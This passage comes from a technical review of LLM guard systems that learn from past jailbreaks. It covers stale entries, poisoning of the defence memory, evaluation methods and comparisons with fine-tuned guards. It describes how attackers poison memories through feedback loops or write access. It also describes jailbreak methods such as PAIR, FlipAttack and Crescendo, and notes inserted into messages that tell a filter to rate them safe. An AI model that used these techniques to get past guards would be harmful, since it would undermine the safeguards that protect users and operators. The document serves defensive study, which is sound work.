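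An unused entry also does little harm in a system that retrieves by similarity, because entries the search doesn't return can't affect a decision. In Hu and Hooi's system, however, the labelling step reads every stored label, so harmless requests can be given even an old one. Removing old labels is therefore more urgent than removing old examples.

### When the policy changes

A change in policy can immediately make an entry wrong. Suppose the bookshop decides that its chatbot may reveal the endings of novels more than 50 years old. Because of the old rule about puzzles, the chatbot will still refuse a teacher who wants a crossword about a Victorian novel. It is more dangerous when the shop bans something it used to permit, because an old condition for allowing requests may let the banned request through.

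After a policy change, complaints would reveal refusals of requests that the new policy allows, but users who benefit from answers it forbids have no reason to report them. Membrane could correct such a refusal by treating it as a mistake and broadening the entry's allow condition, if its reviewer applies the new policy. Hu and Hooi's system has no mechanism for this.

The simplest remedy is to record which part of the policy each entry enforces. When that part changes, the developer can find and review every affected entry before the new policy takes effect. Neither Hu and Hooi nor Choi and colleagues include a field for this in the entry formats they describe. Temporary rules should also have an expiry date that prompts a review, since deleting them automatically could let a known attack work again.

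### When the model changes

A new target model may resist attacks that worked on the old one. In Choi and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, Qwen3-8B without a guard answered 81.3% of FlipAttack prompts and 76.9% of ReNeLLM prompts, while GPT-5-Mini answered 1.2% and 0.6%. A chat service that moved from the first model to the second would gain almost nothing from its memory entries on these attacks, but any false refusals those entries caused would continue.

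The same entries could still be useful for an agent. On AgentHarm, GPT-5-Mini failed to refuse 57.1% of FlipAttack tasks and 58.1% of ReNeLLM tasks. A developer who changes the target model should therefore replay the stored attacks with the memory off, in the setting where the model will be used, and add new variants in case the model resists only the old wording. The developer can then archive entries for attacks that no longer succeed. The developer should also test harmless requests with the memory on and off, because a better model won't necessarily refuse fewer of them. For example, Membrane refused far more of AgentHarm's harmless tasks with Qwen3-32B than with the smaller Qwen3-8B.

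Replacing the embedding model makes similarities between new requests and old stored embeddings meaningless, because each model arranges texts in its own way. If the two models produce embeddings of different lengths, the search will normally stop with an error, but if the lengths match, it may keep returning entries unrelated to the request. Relevant matches then drop suddenly on the day of the change, whereas a change in attackers' methods usually shows up gradually.

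The developer must compute new embeddings for the whole store before switching embedding models. This is quick for Membrane's 200 entries but takes longer for the 50,000 in Chen and colleagues' store. It also requires the original text, which Leng and colleagues' memory of activations doesn't keep. The developer must also adjust the thresholds, because a similarity of 0.85 may mark near-copies under one embedding model and merely related texts under another. Otherwise, Membrane's duplicate check could start to reject useful entries. Testing the new model on requests with known correct matches would reveal both problems before it goes live.

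### When entries conflict or crowd each other out

As a memory grows, two entries may give opposite instructions for the same request. Hu and Hooi's system handles this by applying the strictest response among the matching rules. This is safe against attacks, but a mistaken strict rule will always override a correct lenient one. The system also leaves both rules in the memory, and Hu and Hooi list its inability to resolve such conflicts as a limitation.

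When entries conflict, a small change of wording may retrieve a different entry and reverse the decision. A language model could look for conflicts by comparing entries in pairs. With 200 entries there are 19,900 pairs. Comparing only entries with the same attack strategy would cut this to about 2,100 if the entries were spread evenly over Membrane's nine categories, but it would miss conflicts between categories. When the model finds a conflict, the developer can replay the attacks and harmless requests that led to both entries, then write one entry that handles them all.

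Crowding happens because the reader receives only a few entries at a time. Hu and Hooi's system supplies at most two rules, and Membrane normally supplies five entries. If several old entries closely resemble a request, they can fill every place and exclude a newer entry that would have stopped the attack. Chen and colleagues saw a mild form of this when older multilingual prompts in their store made it harder to retrieve examples of a new translation attack.

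A developer can find crowded-out entries by searching the memory with the attack that led to each entry and checking whether that entry still appears in the results. If it doesn't, the entries that took its place are the first candidates for merging. Before deleting anything, the developer can replay the original attacks and harmless requests, since two entries that look redundant may stop different versions of the same attack.

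## Protecting the memory from poisoned entries

If a language model keeps nothing between requests, a successful jailbreak affects only one conversation. But a self-updating memory turns some of what users send into entries that affect how the system treats everyone else. Anyone who can send a request can therefore try to change later decisions by getting a poisoned entry into the memory.

Suppose a rival wants teachers to stop using the bookshop's chatbot. If the rival's traffic leads the system to mistake vocabulary crosswords for attacks, the system may write a rule against all crosswords and then refuse every teacher who asks for one. The rival has to succeed only once, because the rule stays in force until someone notices it.

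### What an adversary wants and can reach

An adversary may want harmful requests to pass or harmless ones to be refused, and the contents of the memory affect which is feasible. If the memory holds only attacks and refusals, as in Chen and colleagues' defense, a new entry can do little except make refusals more likely. Membrane and SafeHarbor also store conditions for allowing requests, so a false condition could help a harmful request pass.

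The adversary's access matters as much. Someone with an ordinary account can reach the memory only through the feedback loop, by sending traffic that the system misjudges and learns from. They can't choose the entry's wording, because the system's own language model writes it. Someone with write access to the store, such as a dishonest employee or an intruder, can choose every word. If a developer approves each entry, someone with an ordinary account can poison the memory only when the developer approves a false alarm.

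### Membrane's poisoning test

Choi and colleagues tested both aims with both kinds of access. They filled Membrane's memory as in the main HarmBench test, then added poisoned entries at rates of 10% and 20%. They suppressed the standard guard mechanism during the attack, presumably to make poisoning easier. The adversary with write access knew the exact format of an entry and bypassed the learning process. Each aim's test had its own clean memory for comparison.

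| Access | Poison rate | FRR when the aim was refusals | ASR when the aim was to let harm pass | FRR when the aim was to let harm pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean memory) | 0% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Feedback loop | 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Feedback loop | 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Write access, full weight | 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Write access, full weight | 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% | 7.5% |
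| Write access, weight of 0.1 | 10% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Write access, weight of 0.1 | 20% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.8% |

Poisoning raised the attack success rate only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but it raised the false refusal rate from 10.8% to 32.1%. These percentages all fit a test with 240 harmful and 240 harmless requests. If the test was that size, one more harmful request succeeded and 51 more harmless requests were refused. An observed attack success rate of 2.5% would then be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so a small real increase is possible.

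Choi and colleagues attribute the low attack success rate to the guard using entries as background while still applying its own policy. A false condition for allowing requests therefore doesn't force it to allow an obviously harmful one. A false condition for blocking is more effective, because a cautious guard may refuse requests because of it. The result is a denial of service limited to the topics the adversary chose.

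The harmful requests in this test were probably easy to recognise, since only 2.1% got through with a clean memory, compared with 16.0% for PAIR and 22.3% for PAP in Membrane's main test. A poisoned entry might have a larger effect when the guard is already unsure, but the test gives little evidence about that.

It is also unclear how many requests the poison reached. Choi and colleagues report that poisoned entries with full weight appeared in 3.5% to 9.2% of retrieved sets, and that the relevance check removed 35% to 44% of them. But false refusals rose by 21.3 percentage points, which is more than poison in 9.2% of requests could cause. The 3.5% to 9.2% may instead be the share of all retrieved entries. With five entries retrieved per request, poison in 9.2% of entries could affect up to 46% of requests.

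The poison rate in a real service could exceed 20%. In the earlier example, 100,000 requests included 10 successful attacks. If an adversary caused 10 false entries over the same period, half of the new entries would be poisoned.

Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows the guard's prompt and can use it to write conditions for allowing requests, so the low ASR in the table is not evidence of safety against such an attacker. They say this threat calls for access control and monitoring as well as a better guard. They publish Membrane's prompts and code, so a developer who uses them unchanged should assume attackers know the guard's prompt.

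### How a low weight keeps an entry out

Membrane ranks entries by similarity multiplied by a weight *w*:

score = *w* × *s*(*x*, *m*)

Here *s* is the similarity between request *x* and entry *m*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a poisoned entry has a similarity of 0.92 to a request, and a genuine one has a similarity of 0.70. With equal weights, the search ranks the poisoned entry first. If the developer gives unvetted entries a weight of 0.1, the scores are:

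Poisoned entry: 0.92 × 0.1 = 0.092

Genuine entry: 0.70 × 1.0 = 0.70

The genuine entry now ranks first by a wide margin. An unvetted entry can score at most 0.1, and a vetted entry scores less than that only if its cosine similarity to the request is below −0.8, which is very rare for ordinary text. A weight of 0.1 therefore excludes unvetted entries as long as the store holds enough vetted ones to fill the search results. This fits the test, in which the search never returned a poisoned entry at that weight. For the entry at 0.92 to outrank the one at 0.70, the weight would have to be above 0.70/0.92, or about 0.76, but that would raise a poisoned entry's score just as much as a useful one's.

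The weight also protects only against entries that the system recognises as unvetted. In Membrane, entries from the normal learning process receive full weight by default, so poison that arrives through the feedback loop does too. When the system revises an entry, the new text keeps the old entry's weight. A stranger's traffic could therefore change the wording of a reviewed entry without reducing its influence. A safer system would record the source of each revision, weight it separately, and keep using the reviewed version until someone approves the change.

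### Genuine entries as protection

Most research on memory poisoning concerns AI agents that store facts, preferences and past tasks. The attack success rates in these studies are poor estimates of how easily an adversary could poison a defence memory, but some of the safeguards would work the same way there.

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied an agent that answers questions about health records. The attacker tried to make it return one patient's data in place of another's. In most of the tests, the memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the patient in question. The attack succeeded at these rates:

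| Model | Empty memory, 3 entries retrieved | Six genuine entries, 3 retrieved | Six genuine entries, 5 retrieved | Six genuine entries, 10 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6% | 20% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 0% | 13% | 27% |

The genuine entries took up places in the prompt that poisoned ones could have filled. Retrieving more entries weakened this protection because poisoned entries no longer had to rank near the top to be included. In the last column, the attacker had sent four malicious messages, so the memory held about ten entries and the search would have returned nearly all of them.

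Genuine entries should also compete with poisoned ones in a defence memory, which is a reason to start with a reviewed set of entries and retrieve only a few at a time. A system that starts empty, as Hu and Hooi's does, lacks this protection when it writes its first rules. The effect may differ in size in a defence memory, because the study used a single pair of patients and its agent searched by counting differences in spelling, which favoured genuine entries that named the same patient. Competition is also weakest for new attack strategies, because the store has no genuine entries about them yet, and these strategies are the main reason to let a memory learn from traffic.

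### Judging an entry by its text

A filter could try to recognise poison from its wording. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this on Aegis, a memory system he helped to build. The test used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. Plain false statements made up 1.2% of the stored text, but they cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. Aegis's filter refused none of the 360 false statements, though it caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test. A false statement can look exactly like a true one, so a filter needs outside information to tell them apart.

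Other detectors have the same weakness. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the best of four detectors caught 84% of poisoning attempts that contained an obvious command but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. Retraining or adapting three of the detectors to recognise memory poisoning brought no major improvement.

A poisoned entry in a defence memory can also look harmless, since a rule against crosswords contains nothing suspicious. But a developer can test a rule by replaying known requests, which is impossible for a claim about a user's life. The test exposes a poisoned rule only if it includes harmless requests on the topic the adversary chose.

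Asking a language model how far to trust each entry was unreliable. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues combined a model's assessment with other checks, including a comparison with the correct answers, which a live service wouldn't have. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries and stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 and gave each the maximum trust score, but 54 of those were poisoned. Both experiments used attack queries, so neither measures how the system would treat ordinary traffic.

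They also designed trust to fade with age, so that old poisoned entries would gradually lose their influence. Fading had no effect, because one memory was empty and every entry in the other still had full trust. It would also be a doubtful safeguard for a defence memory. If trust halved every 30 days, a poisoned entry and a genuine one written on the same day would lose influence at the same rate, and an adversary could plant a new poisoned entry.

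### Judging an entry by its source

The source of an entry is harder to disguise than its wording. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that a confident tone can earn a malicious entry high trust, and proposes a limit set by the source:

trust = min(trust in source, trust in content)

If an entry from an unknown user scores 0.2 for its source and 0.95 for its content, its trust is 0.2. An average would give it 0.575, so persuasive wording would make up for a doubtful source.

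*Forget to Improve* (2026), which also concerns agents, reports that adding trust in the source kept the success rate of injected entries at zero with 2 to 15 poisoned entries. Without it, the rate stayed near 80%. In a harder test, the rate with source trust reached 30% with 15 poisoned entries, while an unprotected memory reached 75% with only four.

When the system rewrites text, it must keep the record of the text's source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that an agent's own summary can hide that the information came from an untrusted website. This problem especially affects defence memories such as Membrane and Hu and Hooi's system, because a language model writes every entry learned from traffic. If the system records itself as the author, all poison from the feedback loop will appear to come from a trusted source. The record should instead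 name the user and the request that led to the entry.

But a strict limit on untrusted sources can also exclude useful information. Karunanidhi ranked entries by adding a similarity score to a source score. The original source weight made no measurable difference because it could overcome a similarity lead of at most 0.175, and the false statements led by 0.32. He then tried a larger weight, which penalized untrusted entries by 0.245 points. Since similarity contributed at most 0.45 points, an untrusted entry needed a similarity lead of more than 0.54 (0.245/0.45) to rank first.

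The larger weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when the untrusted material was mostly harmless but unnecessary. But when the correct information came from untrusted sources, none of it reached the model for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

A self-updating defence memory is close to that second case, because it learns about new attacks from strangers' input. Choi and colleagues applied the weight of 0.1 only to malicious entries, so their test doesn't measure how much the weight would delay useful learning. If every new entry had a weight of 0.1 until someone reviewed it, Membrane's gains from learning from live traffic would come only after the review.

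As a compromise, Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the search results can be untrusted entries, though he has not built this. A guard that reads five entries could reserve four places for reviewed ones. A genuine new entry could then reach the guard immediately, while poisoned entries could fill at most one place. One poisoned entry might still be enough to cause a false refusal.

### Useful memories are easier to poison

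A memory that stores more can learn faster, but it also gives an attacker more chances to poison it. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the same language model. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. Attackers got a malicious instruction into HERMES's memory in 67% of attempts, compared with 34% for OpenClaw. Once stored, these instructions affected a later session 65% of the time in HERMES and 17% of the time in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

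The study compares two different agents rather than two settings of one agent, so other differences may have contributed to the result. It also doesn't measure how much more useful the freer policy made HERMES. For a defence memory, the comparison supports storing entries only after a confirmed mistake and retrieving only those relevant to the request. SafetyMem puts every rule into every prompt, so a single bad rule would affect all requests.

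Stricter policies need a capable model to apply them. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) protected five types of agent against malicious emails and calendar invitations. Under their strictest policy, one model scores each candidate entry on seven points, including its source and its potential for harm, and a second model checks whether the first was manipulated. The policy admitted an average of 15% of the malicious entries with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. Membrane's main tests used Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size to Llama 3.1 8B, and models of that size may be unable to vet their own memory.

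Torres and colleagues also screened entries when the agent retrieved them. With both defences, attacks changed the agent's behaviour less than 12% of the time on average, or 20% with Llama. Ordinary performance fell slightly. The agent they discuss in most detail was scored from 0 to 1 on how closely its answers matched the correct ones, and its score fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on three of the four models. They did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

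Their retrieval screen treats memories as information and removes directives from untrusted sources. A defence memory can't use this screen unchanged, because rules such as "If the request uses nested role-play, refuse" are directives, and a strict screen would remove every rule learned from traffic. The memory can still present its rules to the guard as evidence to weigh. Rules have more authority in Hu and Hooi's system, where the strictest matching rule decides the response. That should make it harder for a poisoned rule to let an attack through but easier for one to cause refusals.

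Screening can also remove harmless memories when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations. In one, a language model judged each memory as the agent retrieved it. The model dropped only 2.2% of them, but with ten memories per question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An auditor checked a sample of 50 dropped memories and found only two whose content justified removal. The defence had no detectable effect on accuracy, though the test could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

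The ten memories in that test probably overlapped, so losing one often made no difference. In a defence memory, a lost entry might be the only one that describes a new attack. The model also judged each memory without seeing the question or the conversation it came from, which probably made its task harder. Reviewers of a defence memory should see the original request beside each entry.

### Safeguards in order

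The safeguards below start with the record of an entry's source, because most of the others depend on it.

1. Record the source. Each entry should name the user and request it came from, the model that wrote it and anyone who approved it, and the system should keep this record through every summary and revision. *Forget to Improve* tested trust based on sources in agents, and Choi and colleagues used the distinction between vetted and unvetted entries in Membrane. Neither result shows that a defence memory can trace poison that arrived through its feedback loop.

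2. Review an entry before giving it full weight. A reviewer can run it on known attacks and harmless requests, then read the original exchange. The weight of 0.1 worked against entries written directly to Membrane's store. Choi and colleagues did not test the review itself or measure the protection lost while useful entries wait.

3. Treat retrieved text as evidence. The guard's prompt should state that an entry may be wrong and can't override the safety policy. Membrane's low ASR under poisoning fits this approach, but the experiment has no version in which entries did override the policy, so it doesn't isolate the effect. Torres and colleagues tested a related screen in agents, though not against attackers who adapted to it.

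4. Limit how much each user can contribute. If a store holds 80 genuine entries, an adversary needs 20 poisoned ones to make up 20% of the total. With a limit of two entries per account, that would take ten accounts. The limit would also make it harder to fill a store of fixed size, such as Membrane's, with useless entries. None of these studies tested per-user limits, and an adversary with many accounts could get around them.

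5. Keep earlier versions and make them easy to restore. Once a developer identifies a malicious account, the source records should lead to every entry that it influenced, including revisions and generated variants. The developer can then restore the last reviewed version of each. Choi and colleagues note that people can read and delete Membrane's entries individually, but they did not measure how quickly or completely a poisoned memory recovers.

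6. Restrict access to the stored attacks. Write access caused the most damage in Membrane's test, so few people and programs should have it, and the system that answers requests should be unable to change an entry's weight. Read access also needs limits, because the store may contain working jailbreaks and would show an attacker which strategies it doesn't cover. The poisoning test shows what can happen when someone gains write access, but it doesn't compare ways to prevent that.

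## Testing the defence and comparing it with retraining

If the memory already holds the attacks used in a test, a low attack success rate shows only that the system can look them up. A developer therefore has to decide which attacks to leave out before filling the memory.

### Withholding whole strategies

New harmful requests in a familiar disguise are an easy test, because a system that recognises the disguise will stop most of them. An altered disguise is harder, such as Morse code when the memory holds only a Caesar cipher. A withheld attack, whose strategy is missing from the memory, best approximates an attack that has just been invented. Developers should report the three results separately, because the average can look good even if most withheld attacks succeed.

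Attacks with different names can share a strategy. PAIR and TAP both use a language model to keep rewriting a prompt, so a memory of TAP attacks already contains examples of PAIR's strategy. When Choi and colleagues left PAIR out of Membrane's memory but kept TAP in, PAIR's success rate on HarmBench was 17.2%, compared with 16.0% when PAIR was included. When they left out PAP, its success rate rose from 22.3% to 46.6%. The memory was also smaller when an attack was withheld, which may explain part of that rise. A stricter test would group the attacks by how they work and withhold a whole group at once.

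### Deciding before learning

A system that updates its own memory must answer each request before it learns from it. Let *M*ₜ be the memory built only from requests that came before request *x*ₜ, and let *h* be 1 if the judge finds the response harmful and 0 if not. Over *T* attacks, the success rate is:

ASR = (1/*T*) Σ *h*(*x*ₜ, *f*(*x*ₜ; *M*ₜ))

Suppose the first 5 of 100 attacks succeed, the system then writes a rule, and the rule stops the other 95. The attack success rate is 5%. If the system learned from all 100 attacks and then faced them again, the rate would be 0%, but a real service can't learn from attacks before it faces them. The rate at the end of the stream is also worth reporting because it shows how well the system does once it has adapted.

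The order of the attacks can change the result. The system writes its first rule from whichever attack succeeds first, and if that attack is unusual, the rule may not stop the others. Choi and colleagues ran their live tests in 15 random orders on HarmBench and 8 on AgentHarm. Hu and Hooi also made their system answer before learning, but they used one fixed order for each attack, so their results don't show how much performance depends on which attacks come first.

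### Testing harmless requests as the memory grows

A developer should measure false refusals at several memory sizes, using harmless requests that share the stored attacks' wording or disguise. Wang and colleagues did this with ShieldLearner, the forerunner of SafetyMem, though their harmless requests did not match the attacks' disguises. As they increased the number of attacks it learned from, from 10 to 100, the attack success rate with GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 58.9% to 26.7%, but the false refusal rate rose from 20.5% to 30.5%. They would not have seen this increase if they had tested only the largest size, and it led them to add harmless prompts to the material the system learns from.

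A test also needs more harmless requests than attacks, because even a very low false refusal rate matters when attacks are rare. A test with 320 harmless prompts can't distinguish between false refusal rates of 0.1% and 1%, because it would probably show few or no refusals at either rate.

### Choosing a judge

The judge should be a different model from the guard, so that the two are less likely to overlook the same kinds of harm. Hu and Hooi used GPT-4o-mini to score their results and the protected model to detect failures during use. But both models follow the same scoring instructions and use the same threshold of 7 out of 10. If those instructions cause a judge to underrate some kind of harmful answer, the system writes no rule for it and the test doesn't count it as a successful attack. Having people score a sample of the answers would expose this problem.

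Searching for refusal phrases is a poor substitute for a judge. Hu and Hooi's list of phrases includes "legally", "creativity" and "awesome coffee", any of which could appear in a helpful answer and cause it to be counted as a refusal. More often in their results, the search counted an attack as successful because the answer contained no listed phrase, even though it gave the attacker nothing useful. For FlipAttack against AegisLLM on Qwen2.5-7B, the phrase search produced a success rate of 61%, compared with 1% when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

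Choi and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the judge. They had GPT-5-Mini repeat all 14,584 judgements behind their main results, using the same responses. On AgentHarm, the two judges agreed more than 99.6% of the time for every defence, and no rate changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. On HarmBench, the choice of judge mattered more for the model without a guard. Its average attack success rate was 10.4 points higher with GPT-5-Mini, because GPT-5-Mini counted more of the encoded answers as harmful. A second judge is therefore especially useful in tests of ciphers and other encodings.

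### Letting the attacker adapt

Choi and colleagues' tests mostly used attacks that were written against a model with no guard and then replayed against the guarded one. This measures protection against attackers who don't know about the defence. A harder test would let the attacker send requests to the complete system, see which ones it blocks, and revise them. Later tests should also give the attacker the guard's instructions, and then the contents of the memory.

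The number of attempts has to appear beside the result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Real attempts at one request are not independent, since some requests are much easier to get through than others, but a low success rate per attempt can still offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

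Hu and Hooi say in their abstract and conclusion that their system remains robust against an adaptive attack that combines several disguises to avoid triggering its rules. However, they don't describe how they ran this attack, and they give no success rate for it in the main results or the appendix.

On Vicuna-7B, most adaptive attacks got past both of the simpler memories, fixed refusals and the fixed-wording version of RePD. Research on adaptive attackers in 2025 and 2026 found that most of the published defences it tested failed once attackers tuned their methods to them. However, the best-known study included no defence with a memory of past attacks.

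An attacker can also address the guard directly. Peng and colleagues found that ordinary many-shot jailbreaks never got past Llama Guard 2, a Meta filter, because the harmful examples were visible to it. Attacks got through when the researchers added a note to each user message saying that the message was safe and that the filter should assess it as safe. A guard that reads a memory is usually a language model too, so a tester should try similar notes against it, including ones saying that the stored entries don't apply.

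### What a score near zero means

A test with no successful attacks doesn't establish that the success rate is zero. Choi and colleagues report Wilson intervals, a standard way to calculate the range of true rates compatible with a result. When a test has *n* independent trials and no successes, the upper end of the 95% interval is:

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

For 320 trials, this is 3.84 / 323.84, or about 1.2%. A common shortcut, 3/*n*, gives 0.9%, because it asks only how high the rate could be and not how low. By either method, Membrane's score of 0.0% against FlipAttack is compatible with a true rate near 1%. The upper limit falls slowly as the test grows:

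| Trials with no success | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 176 | 2.1% |
| 320 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% |
| 5,000 | 0.08% |
| 20,000 | 0.02% |

Choi and colleagues ran Membrane three times but calculated each interval from a single run, because the later runs repeated the same 320 requests and so didn't add the information that new prompts would. The intervals also apply only to the kind of attack tested, so even 20,000 FlipAttack prompts would provide little evidence about how Membrane handles a disguise that works differently.

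Intervals are wider when the rate is near 50%, where the margin is ±5.4 percentage points with 320 prompts and ±7.3 with AgentHarm's 176. Choi and colleagues advise treating two guards as equal if they differ by less than this margin. When both guards are tested on the same prompts, a developer can learn more by counting the prompts that one stops and the other allows, since the prompts on which they agree don't show which is better.

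### SafetyMem's scores on standard attacks

Wang and colleagues report far lower rates than these for SafetyMem on HarmBench and AdvBench. Across six models and five attacks, including PAIR, GCG and DeepInception, every success rate was between 0.01% and 0.04%. The average for LLaMA3-8B was 0.02%, compared with 22.85% without the defence.

A rate of 0.02% means one success in 5,000 trials. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests and AdvBench has 520, so running an attack once on each request would give 920 trials, and one success would be a rate of 0.11%. For one success to round to 0.01%, there must be at least 6,667 trials. Wang and colleagues could have reached that number by running each request about eight times or by making many versions of it, but they don't state how many prompts or runs they used. Without that information, readers can't calculate confidence intervals for the scores.

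The scoring also has to be almost perfect to produce such figures. Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to decide whether each answer was harmful. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, the reported success rate would be at least 0.1%, even if SafetyMem had stopped every attack. Short refusals are easy to recognise as safe, so a very low error rate is possible. Any harmful answers it missed would lower the reported rate. The paper does not report checking Llama Guard 3 against human judgements.

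The test seems to have been easy. On Vicuna-7B, the same table shows PAIR succeeding 40.03% of the time with no defence and 0.73% with fixed refusal examples. When Wei and colleagues tested fixed refusals on that model, PAIR succeeded 59% of the time without them and 48% with them. The harmful requests and the judges differed, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The PAIR prompts may have been written against the undefended model and then replayed, which would make them much easier to stop than prompts that adapt to the defence. The five attacks also included DAN prompts, and SafetyMem's memory was built partly from DAN templates.

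SafetyMem's result on the harder WildJailbreak prompts is a better guide. With LLaMA3-8B, 15.8% of those 483 attacks succeeded (95% interval about 13% to 19%). The standard scores do support the weaker claim that SafetyMem stopped more of these attacks than the six other defences in the same test.

### RapidResponseBench: retraining after one example

In November 2024, before most of these memories existed, Peng and colleagues published RapidResponseBench, a test of how well a defence adapts to a newly discovered jailbreak. Its six attack strategies are PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, ciphers and Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and moves towards a forbidden topic over several turns.

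For each strategy, the defence is given a few successful attacks, then tested on others made in the same way and on altered versions it hasn't seen. Crescendo's altered version, for example, encodes the user's messages in Base64 or replaces letters with numbers. The requests used to adapt the defence are not reused in testing. Peng and colleagues protected GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, mostly with Llama Guard 2 in front of them, and measured false refusals on WildChat. Llama-3-70B judged the answers.

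They compared five methods, all of which could use up to 1,000 generated variants of each attack:

| Method | How it adapts | Attacks of the same form | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes patterns that match the attack | Success rate cut more than 15-fold after one example | Much less effective |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier learns from embeddings of attacks and harmless prompts | Improves with more examples | Much less effective |
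| Few-shot guard | The guard reads the five most similar stored attacks | Improves with more examples | Loses less than the two methods above |
| Defence prompt | The system adds a stored safety reminder chosen by similarity | Improves with more examples | Sometimes more effective |
| Fine-tuned guard | The guard trains on the attacks, their variants and harmless prompts | Success rate cut by 99.6% after one example | Success rate cut by 93.6% after one example |

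Both percentages are relative reductions. If half of the attacks had succeeded before, a cut of 99.6% would leave 0.2% of all attacks succeeding, and a cut of 93.6% would leave 3.2%. Peng and colleagues also describe the first result as a reduction by a factor of more than 240. The test used 100 requests for each combination of strategy and model, excluding one combination that never worked, so it had about 1,700 attacks of the original form. A reduction that large could leave at most about seven successes, so the improvement is clearly large but the exact factor is uncertain.

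The few-shot guard is the closest of the five to RAD and other guards with a memory. Peng and colleagues show its success rates only as curves, but they write that it did worse than the fine-tuned guard on both forms of attack.

Several details of the setup put the few-shot guard at a disadvantage. It was shown only attacks, while the fine-tuned guard was also trained on an equal number of harmless prompts. It relied on a small embedding model, and Llama Guard 2 can process only 8,192 tokens. The system cut the middle out of longer inputs, and five stored many-shot attacks could easily exceed the limit. Later memories add harmless counterparts, general rules or a relevance check, none of which this guard had. The benchmark therefore shows that fine-tuning beat a basic memory, but not how it would compare with Membrane or SafetyMem.

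The defence prompt is also a kind of memory, because the system stores a reminder for each known attack and looks up the best match. When each method had one example per strategy and no generated variants, the defence prompt stopped more attacks than either the fine-tuned guard or the text patterns. Adding generated variants greatly improved the fine-tuned guard but hardly helped the defence prompt. So a memory may be the better choice in the first hours after an attack appears, before a developer has produced enough training material.

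### The case against fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about retrieval and fine-tuning. They say that Safety Context Retrieval is more robust than the approach in *Rapid Response*, which they describe as useful only against new attacks. The memory in Safety Context Retrieval also contains 50,000 ordinary harmful requests, so it offers some protection against common attacks from the start.

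This argument about what each defence covers depends on a narrow view of retraining. A developer can include common attacks when fine-tuning a guard, and Llama Guard 2 already blocks many harmful requests without further training.

Chen and colleagues used material from RapidResponseBench, so their results can be roughly compared with Peng and colleagues'. With 100 stored examples of each attack, ReNeLLM still succeeded 9.7% of the time and Skeleton Key 20.4%. After one observed example of each strategy, Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned guard let through about 1.3% of attacks on average across all six strategies, including the altered versions. The comparison is inexact because the two papers used different judges and mostly different target models, and Peng and colleagues had a filter in place from the start. Still, the figures don't support the claim that retrieval stops more attacks than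 fine-tuning.

The objection about cost depends on which model the developer retrains. Peng and colleagues trained their filter with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, and *B* and *A* are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape. The rank *r* sets how thin they are, and α scales the correction. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With *r* = 8, as in these tests, *B* and *A* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training the filter took one pass through up to about 12,000 prompts in groups of 32, or about 375 steps. That probably takes hours on one modern machine, far less time than retraining a large chatbot.

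### Training and memory with the same examples

The fine-tuned guards in Choi and colleagues' main results, such as Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner, were not trained on the examples that filled Membrane's memory, so those results compare a memory with guards that had not been updated. To compare updating a memory with retraining a guard, Choi and colleagues also used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B and Llama Guard 3 on exactly the interactions that Membrane learned from. They trained each guard three times, in versions for known attacks and for a withheld attack.

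They then sent the guards ordinary prompts with no jailbreak:

| Guard | XSTest, harmless refused | XSTest, harmful blocked | OR-Bench-Hard, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.0% | 89.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with Membrane's memory | 9.1% | 89.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for known attacks | 26.9% | 96.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for a withheld attack | 52.5% | 99.3% | 94.1% |
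| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 82.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, trained for known attacks | 4.4% | 92.9% | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, trained for a withheld attack | 23.0% | 97.6% | 85.1% |

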